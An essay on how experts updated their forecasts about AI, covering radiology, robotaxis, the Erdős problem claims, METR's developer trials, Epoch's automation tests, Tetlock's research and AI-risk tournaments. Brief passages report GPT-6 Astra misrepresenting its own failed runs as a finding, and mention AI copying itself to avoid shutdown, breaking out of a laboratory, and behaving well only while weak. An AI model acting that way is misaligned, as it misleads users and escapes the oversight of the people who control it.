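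The most famous problem left was P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, the probability on a prediction market that someone would resolve it before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but he also thought 5% had been too low.

The market's move from 5% to 50% changed the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified if the week's news was 19 times as likely in a world where someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 as in one where nobody does. The Riemann proof alone hardly seems strong enough, since it belongs to another field. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, released three days later on 23 November, is more relevant because researchers had treated the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Herbst (2026) in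 *167 Years, Then a Week*. If the right starting point was 20% instead of 5%, the news needed to be only four times as likely.

The market gave a 16% chance that someone would resolve the problem and others would verify the solution within 37 days. Mowshowitz thought this was possible but that 16% was too high. He thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low and inconsistent with one another.

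## Claims that did not hold up: when doubt was right

Forecasters who had been too pessimistic about AI's ability in mathematics had good reason to expect more from AI, but not to raise their expectations after every announcement. Suppose someone starts with 10% credence in some claim about AI and doubles the odds after each of five announcements. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or about 78%. If three of the announcements turn out to be false, the two real results support odds of only 4:9, or about 31%, but someone who doesn't undo the other three updates will stay at 78%.

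Doubts about AI proved right in several well-known cases between 2016 and 2026. They were most useful when the doubter proposed a specific test that someone could run, and then accepted the result.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years. According to Inside Story, he added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, both leading AI researchers, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody pushed back.

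Over the next ten years, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals could not find enough of them. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55%, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

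Gans separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training. The advice also assumed that reading scans was most of the job, that demand for scans would not grow much, and that hospitals could let a machine do the final reading. None of these assumptions held. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. The advice would therefore have been bad even if Hinton had been right about the scans. Radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so hospitals would have lacked the 2016 trainees during a shortage.

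Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. His original words partly support this, but the clarification doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

One of the best tests of the prediction is a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and usually only one radiologist read those with a low score. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results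 had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

These results are impressive, but the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it did not test whether AI alone would do better than either. Much of the saving came from dropping the second reader, which would not help in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram. Ten years after Hinton spoke, the trial fits his revised view better than his original one.

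In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the economist Christoph Herpfer concludes that a job will not go away until AI can do all of its tasks. That may be true, but an occupation can shrink long before it disappears. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because demand for scans grew, and demand for other occupations' work may not grow as fast.

### Cars that could drive anywhere

Car makers were just as confident about self-driving cars. In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that the company would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford had backed, shut down in 2022. Tesla did not offer paid robotaxi rides until June 2025, when it started with a few cars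 in Austin, each with an employee on board.

People who forecast that driverless taxis would operate somewhere by 2020 were right. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By 2025 it also carried passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it has since added other cities. But Waymo prepares each area in advance, while many forecasts were about cars that could go almost anywhere a person could drive.

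Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had explained in *Driving to Safety* (2016) why a good demonstration was weak evidence. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the probability that it would cover n miles without a death would be

e<sup>−1.09 × n / 100,000,000</sup>

Even a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than human drivers. No company was near that distance in 2016. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. Waymo has reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on similar roads.

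Kalra and Paddock's argument implied that a few years of test drives could not prove self-driving cars safe, but not that the cars would never work. A doubter who relied on it in 2016 could therefore accept Waymo's later record without giving up the argument. Musk and Fields, like Herbert Simon with his chess forecast, may have been wrong mainly about timing.

### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

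In October 2025, a fairly careful statement about AI and mathematics turned into a false claim. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

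The list belongs to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, who called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Bloom also wrote that the model's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough".

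Bloom's objection was specific, and anyone who doubted it could look up the papers. It implied nothing about what a later model could do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes another mistake that the same check soon caught. On Christmas morning, an undergraduate named Kevin Barreto announced that he and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

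By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its model had solved four problems on Bloom's list and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Since nine of those 13 problems (69%) already had an answer, it was still sensible at that stage to suspect that a new "solution" was an old one.

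In May, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Anyone who had concluded from the October episode that AI could not produce new mathematics was wrong. But people who had learned to ask for a literature check and an independent reading of the proof could accept the result immediately. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so a forgotten refutation was unlikely. Nine mathematicians also vouched for the proof.

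Bloom accepted the result and, with three other mathematicians, used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can grow. His doubts have since shifted to people who cannot check an AI's work and post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, experts expected AI to speed up programmers a great deal. METR tested this with a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

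They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks in their own project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

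The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier studies of programmers at work had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without helping programmers get more done. The table converts the trial's percentages into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
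| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but even the low end was far from the speed-up of nearly 40% that the experts had predicted. The raw difference was 34%, which the researchers adjusted down because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

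Screen recordings showed the developers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Domenic Denicola, who took part, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Developers this familiar with a project often know which lines to change before an AI system has found the right file.

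Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help in smaller projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even these developers. The trial was also small and relied on developers to report their own times. It therefore did not support the general claim that AI makes programmers slower. But it was strong evidence that the experts' forecasts were wrong for this kind of work, and that developers could not tell from experience whether AI was saving them time.

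### Whether the slowdown lasted

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had returned from the original trial took 18% less time, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these results unreliable and suspect that the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

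Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

Despite its famous earlier result, METR said that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its experiment could not show by how much. It then tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but median answers about the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged themselves in 2025. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR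 could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. The researchers gave everyone the same programming task and eight hours to work on it, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task and had no group without AI, so it measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total benefit of either.

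METR also studied a whole company, and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

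The 19% slowdown is still a good measurement of how the AI tools of early 2025 affected experienced developers working on familiar code. It probably does not hold for programmers in 2026, and METR does not claim that it does. Two lessons from the trial have lasted better. People still seem to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster coding does not automatically produce more software. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI made coding more productive, but that code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) discusses another group's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

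### Equal scores and unequal work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which publishes an index combining models' scores on many benchmarks, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

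A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the benchmark index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Melanie Mitchell questioned comparing a model's score with a person's, but Epoch's results suggest that the same score can mean different things even for two models. One likely reason is that benchmarks favour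 tasks that are easy to grade, while the models in the October test did worst on open-ended work that needed judgement.

The test covers a few tasks at one organisation, so the gap between Astra and Fable may be different elsewhere. Its advantage is that it ties Epoch's doubts about automation to a threshold that a model can pass. In an earlier attempt to automate his own job, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. AI has already passed the threshold on one task, basic chart-making, which Epoch removed from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

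## What distinguishes those who updated well

Someone who updates well changes a belief in proportion to the evidence, whichever way it points, and also adjusts any other beliefs that depend on that one. Epoch AI updated well on a small scale when it set a standard for automating its own work and handed over part of its chart-making once a model met that standard.

People often leave out those related beliefs. Take Douglas Hofstadter after Deep Blue, with invented numbers. Suppose he had been 90% sure that a machine needs general intelligence to reach the top of any deep human skill, and the match reduced this to 30%. Suppose he also gave a machine without general intelligence a 5% chance of writing great music if he was right about deep skills, and a 50% chance if he was wrong. His forecast for such music should have risen from

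0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%

to

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 36.5%

although nothing had happened in music. Instead he decided that chess was an exception.

A correct forecast can also be lucky. Hiroshi Yamashita predicted to within a year when a program would beat a Go professional, but he did so by extending a trend that soon slowed. A reader of Aaronson's post about his 2009 forecast told him he had been wrong for the right reasons, and Eliezer Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. That seems about half right. Yudkowsky did expect AI to arrive by a different route, but Aaronson's uncertainty implied a real chance of an early arrival.

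### The nine cases side by side

The table takes one expectation on record from each case, and one objection that somebody raised after the result.

| Case | Expectation on record | Response | Objection raised | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Hofstadter: a program that can beat anyone will have general intelligence | He decided that chess does not require thought | The machine plays without thinking | Its methods did not spread far beyond chess, but other machines later wrote fluently |
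| Image recognition, 2012 | Malik: neural networks cannot compete with hand-designed features | He tested them himself and changed his mind | They may work only for classification | They also won at object detection |
| Go, 2016 | Coulom: a win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | Marcus stressed the program's limits | It needed human games and a search method | AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but still needed search |
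| GPT-3, 2020 | Gwern: models this large may be hard to justify | He admitted that he had been wrong | Marcus and Davis: it only learns correlations between words | GPT-4 answered all their test questions |
| GPT-4, 2023 | LeCun: no text model will learn that an object moves with its table | He kept his general view and changed his examples | Text contains too little about the world | General models still could not learn to drive as a teenager does |
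| Reasoning models, 2024 | Chollet: language models cannot adapt to new tasks | He accepted the result the same day | o3 fails some very easy puzzles | His next test lasted less than two years |
| Forecasts, 2022 | Hypermind's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH | They raised their forecasts, but not enough | The software limited how unsure they could be | Their next MMLU forecast was too low again |
| Open problems, 2026 | Howlett: AI is nowhere near solving major ones | Gowers looked for reasons why the first was easy, then bet on more | Counterexamples are easier than proofs | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
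| Programming trial, 2025 | Experts: AI will save nearly 40% of the time | METR limited its finding to experienced developers on familiar code | Better tools may remove the slowdown | Later data pointed to a speed-up, though unreliably |

Several rows in the table would look quite different if they described another researcher. LeCun hardly changed his views in response to GPT-4, for example, but Hofstadter dropped one he had held for decades.

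Some of these people faced harder questions than others. Vision researchers had an accepted test and a fairly narrow claim to judge. The result of the 1997 chess match was clear, but people had not agreed beforehand what a win would imply about thinking. After GPT-4, people had to judge a broad ability from exams written for humans, and could attribute the same score to skill or to leaked questions. It would be a little unfair to hold Malik up as an example to LeCun, because Malik had to make up his mind about object detection and LeCun about intelligence.

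### Foxes, hedgehogs and their excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a government would keep power at the next election. The project collected some 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins writes that the experts barely did better than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes the same probability. They did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

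Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, but their experience did not. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes" if they combine many small ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more after a surprise. They moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Hedgehogs moved 19% as far, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. If a success should raise someone's credence from 20% to 71%, the typical fox would stop at about 50% and the typical hedgehog at about 30%.

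After a failed forecast, Tetlock's experts often said that they had nearly been right, or that the event was still coming and only the date was wrong. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse. Almost none of the experts applied the same excuses to people who had predicted the opposite.

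AI researchers whose predictions fail often say they were wrong only about the timing, and sometimes they are right. Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion, and one arrived 30 years late. A critic who says that language models will hit a wall eventually is making the same excuse in advance. A fair test is whether the person gives a new date and would allow an opponent the same delay.

Foxes have a weakness too: they can assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock split a simple question, whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes, apparently because foxes found every scenario too easy to imagine. When the foxes scaled their numbers back down, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Someone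 who is good at picturing how AI might develop could easily make the same mistake.

Collins also reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. A field may therefore do well with some stubborn people in it, provided they are stubborn about different things. LeCun kept believing in neural networks for years when most vision researchers had given up on them. A careful forecaster in 2005 might have advised him to work on something else, but the field later needed what he had built.

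### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Foxes showed less of this hindsight bias. Some of the evidence in the nine cases has the same problem, since Malik's remark to Hinton about what would change the field's mind is known only from Malik's later account. AF, another of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that people can easily pick out the warning signs once they know which ones mattered, but that there is too much noise beforehand.

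The cases are also a biased sample, because they were included for being striking. Few people remember an expert who correctly predicted that a task was ten years away. We can therefore use the cases to study how people behave when such a forecast fails, but not to estimate how often that happens.

Nine cases are also too few to separate the possible causes of good updating. Image recognition had an accepted test, hidden labels, public code and a sceptic who had said what would change his mind, and any of these might have been enough. Following the same people for years would help, but researchers have rarely done this. The 2019 survey of AI researchers included only 49 who had also given a date in 2016. Public statements can also mislead about when someone changed their mind. Anyone who dated Hofstadter's change of mind from his 2023 interview, for example, would be wrong by years.

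### Frequent small revisions

Tetlock's later work followed ordinary forecasters much more closely. From 2011 to 2015 he and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 of its forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. Forecasters could revise their answers whenever they liked until a question closed, and each day's forecast received a Brier score:

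2 × (1 − f)<sup>2</sup>

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold by 2025, which would score 1.91.

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often forecasters revised, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed a forecast by re-entering it unchanged. A forecaster who starts at 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made two revisions with an average size of 28 points. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. The less skilled tended to confirm their first answer, or to revise rarely and by large amounts.

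Revising often and revising in small steps seem to help for different reasons. Frequent revisers looked at more information and improved over time. People who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts were already good and needed less correction. Small steps are therefore partly a sign of good judgement rather than a way to get it, and could be bad advice for someone who starts far too low. Hypermind's forecasters needed to revise their forecasts substantially after the first year's results, but their revisions were too small.

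*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The organisers assigned the training at random, so the people who got it were probably no better to begin with. According to Scientific American, those people also revised more often and in smaller steps. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that open-mindedness, time spent thinking, and work in teams that discuss their reasons also predict accuracy.

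In AI, however, a lot of evidence can arrive in one day, as it did with AlphaGo, which seldom happens in world politics. A large revision may then be right. Bayes' rule limits only how often such revisions should happen. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 100 claims. About five of the claims should come true. About half of the claims that reach 50% at some point should also come true, so no more than about ten should reach 50%. A forecaster who goes from 5% to 50% on one claim has done nothing wrong, but one who does so on thirty of the hundred either starts too low or overreacts to news.

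### Naming the terms in advance

In the nine cases, researchers who stated in advance how they would judge a result generally updated well. Miles Brundage said before the Lee Sedol match how he would interpret either result, and Paul Christiano and Alexei Efros both conceded when they lost bets with written terms.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) explains why numbers help. People can take "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, so whoever says it can hardly be wrong. Evgenii, one of Aaronson's commenters, took more of a risk in 2023 by giving numbers, which he expected someone to dig up one day. He estimated that by 2033 models would be the equivalent of 100 to 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, counting better algorithms as well as size, and that matching the best people at any task would take the equivalent of 100,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's size.

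Making a testable claim is not enough to ensure that a researcher updates well. LeCun's claim about the object on the table was as easy to test as any in the nine cases, but unlike Christiano, he had not said what he would conclude if it failed. Written terms may help mainly because other people can hold a forecaster to them, and less because they change how the forecaster thinks. Scott Alexander withdrew his early claim to have won the bet about ravens and llamas only after others had judged the pictures.

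People who volunteer to write down what would change their minds are already more willing than most to change them, which probably explains some of the apparent benefit of writing it down.

### Using the system

Hands-on experience sometimes helped researchers update well. Malik learned what neural networks could do by building R-CNN. When somebody asked GPT-3 the same question several times, the results refuted the charge that people at OpenAI were writing its answers by hand. Marcus and Davis, by contrast, had to pass their prompts to GPT-3 through a colleague, which made it harder to tell whether a failure came from the model or from the wording of the prompt.

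Yet some of the people with the most experience made the worst forecasts. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, was about eight years too pessimistic. LK2, a commenter on Aaronson's post, had started using neural networks in particle physics 20 years earlier, when a "huge" one had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and said they would "NEVER" have predicted ChatGPT. Working with such small networks may even have made it harder to imagine one with billions of connections.

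The developers in METR's trial used AI for hours on their own projects and still believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Using a system is a good way to learn what it can do today, but a much poorer way to learn what its successor will do or how it compares with working without it. METR needed a control group to make that comparison.

### Theories that helped and theories that blinded

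OpenAI had a formula for how prediction error falls with computing power, and spent millions of dollars expecting it to hold. Brundage predicted that AlphaGo had a good chance of winning, based on a curve relating its hardware to its strength. Both theories were useful because they made numerical predictions that the next result could contradict, even though neither explained intelligence.

Dreyfus's theory of human attention and the learning theory of 2010 mainly predicted what would not work. Misha Belkin, who believed the learning theory at the time, told Aaronson that he didn't think anyone could have foreseen the progress from the methods that existed then. He may be right about 2010, but a theory that mainly predicts failure also discourages people from trying the experiment that would refute it. This may have happened to Aaronson in 2014, when he deferred to the experts about chatbots.

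The same theory can lead a researcher to both useful tests and weakly supported guesses. Chollet's ideas about intelligence led him to design a test that language models failed for years, and later to guess, on little evidence, that o3 worked much as he had recommended.

This fits Tetlock's results only loosely. Gwern had one big idea, which makes him more of a hedgehog than a fox, and in 2020 he was closer to the truth than most of the people who disagreed with him. Tetlock's foxes did better on average over thousands of questions, but a hedgehog can still do well if his one idea happens to be good.

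### A stake in the old method

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the small research areas where they had worked with similar areas whose leading figures were still alive.

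After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase was largest among the most cited papers. By the study's estimates, non-collaborators produced about 38% more papers that ended up in the most cited 1%. Many of these researchers came from other areas and drew on different literature. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away.

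Azoulay and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs, so their study does not test the common reading of Planck's remark, that old scientists refuse to change their minds. They note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept radical new ideas more slowly than beginners. They also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences.

Computer vision changed while its established researchers were still active. Malik and the groups at Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo had all relied on hand-designed features, and they switched to neural networks within about two years. Azoulay's results suggest that the ImageNet contest may have helped, since a team of outsiders could enter on the same terms as everyone else without first challenging anybody's authority.

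A stake in the new method seems to distort judgement at least as much as a stake in the old one. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong about radiologists, Elon Musk about robotaxis, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI about ten Erdős problems. All three had reasons to want the technology to succeed. Each had less to lose from a false claim than the people who might have relied on it, such as a medical student choosing a specialty.

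### Results anyone can check

Of the candidate explanations, outsiders' ability to check the result has the best record. Rival teams reran AlexNet's method within a year. Mathematicians could look up the papers that made Weil's claim false, and a year later they could run a proof checker on the Riemann proof. In all three cases, people who began on opposite sides came to agree about what had happened, usually within months or even hours.

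People who accepted the same result still disagreed about what it meant. Hofstadter and Drew McDermott accepted every fact about Deep Blue but disagreed about whether it was thinking. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo Zero. De Toffoli and Duede called the Riemann proof an empty triumph without finding a mistake in it. A checkable result is difficult to dismiss and risky to explain away, but people can still reclassify it. They can also absorb it, since a result that nobody disputes is perhaps the easiest kind to get used to.

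Researchers also have to be willing to check. Aaronson recalls people ridiculing him for taking GPT-3 seriously when they could have tried it themselves. He writes that once he had seen the evidence, he did not "invent convoluted reasons" to dismiss it. He also thinks that anyone who says the world might soon change in a particular way will be ridiculed, while people who expect everything to stay the same seldom are. If so, a researcher who updates correctly may be ridiculed until the next result arrives.

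### When months of argument changed little

When a disputed event is decades away, people have only arguments to go on. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially moved the other side. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully applying Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirming evidence when a result is unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI did make especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

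This explanation fits the worried participants better than the superforecasters, who did not change their views either. Under Bayes' rule, two people can also hear the same argument and still disagree if each has a low opinion of the other's judgement on the subject.

A smaller project in spring 2023 looked for the source of the disagreement. The table combines figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). All forecasts are medians.

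| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
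| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Many participants said that even the small changes in their views were not caused by the discussion. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how quickly it would far exceed human ability and what would follow.

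The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A reader of the institute's summary thought that an argument that doesn't persuade good forecasters is probably weak, because long arguments about the future usually fail. Another replied, in effect, that the concerned group had no choice, because people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect no break can point to the past. Aaronson had noticed the same uneven burden of proof in himself. The first reader's point also depends on superforecasters being good at this subject, and they did poorly on it in the 2022 tournament. The project had only 22 participants, and the concerned ones came through its funder and the effective altruism community, so neither group represents its side very well.

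The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. A low figure is partly to be expected, because anyone confident that the next few years would make them more worried should already be more worried.

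Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. This makes sense, since both already expected very capable AI by 2100, but it means that results like the nine above could have surprised many participants without bringing the groups much closer together. For both groups, a better predictor was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be a reasonable way to use other people's judgement, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, no one has to be the first to look at the evidence.

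## What the record implies for reading warning signs

A warning sign is an observation that should raise concern about danger from AI, ideally one named in advance. The signs people have named are mostly capabilities, such as winning at Go or proving a famous conjecture. But the sceptical and concerned forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 nearly agreed about how capable AI would become, and their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold, so evidence of capability alone was unlikely to bring them together.

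The article *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a "warning shot" from a "fire alarm". A warning shot is dangerous behaviour, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm is a feat that people widely agree means AGI is near. Gold at the mathematical Olympiad might have been one, but people never agreed on such a feat. Even after AI beat people at chess and Go and made art, most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

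One valid proof shows that a system can produce proofs. Concluding that the system is dangerous also requires believing that it would do harm given the chance, or that a person would use it to do harm, and in either case that the safeguards would fail. Nobody wants to create the situation that would test these beliefs directly. A long record of good behaviour is limited evidence, because a system that behaves well when it can do little damage may behave differently when it can do a lot. Researchers studying self-driving cars can count minor crashes long before they have enough data on deaths, but people disagree about whether small incidents with AI reveal anything about large ones.

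### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they glance at one another and see other people trying to look calm.

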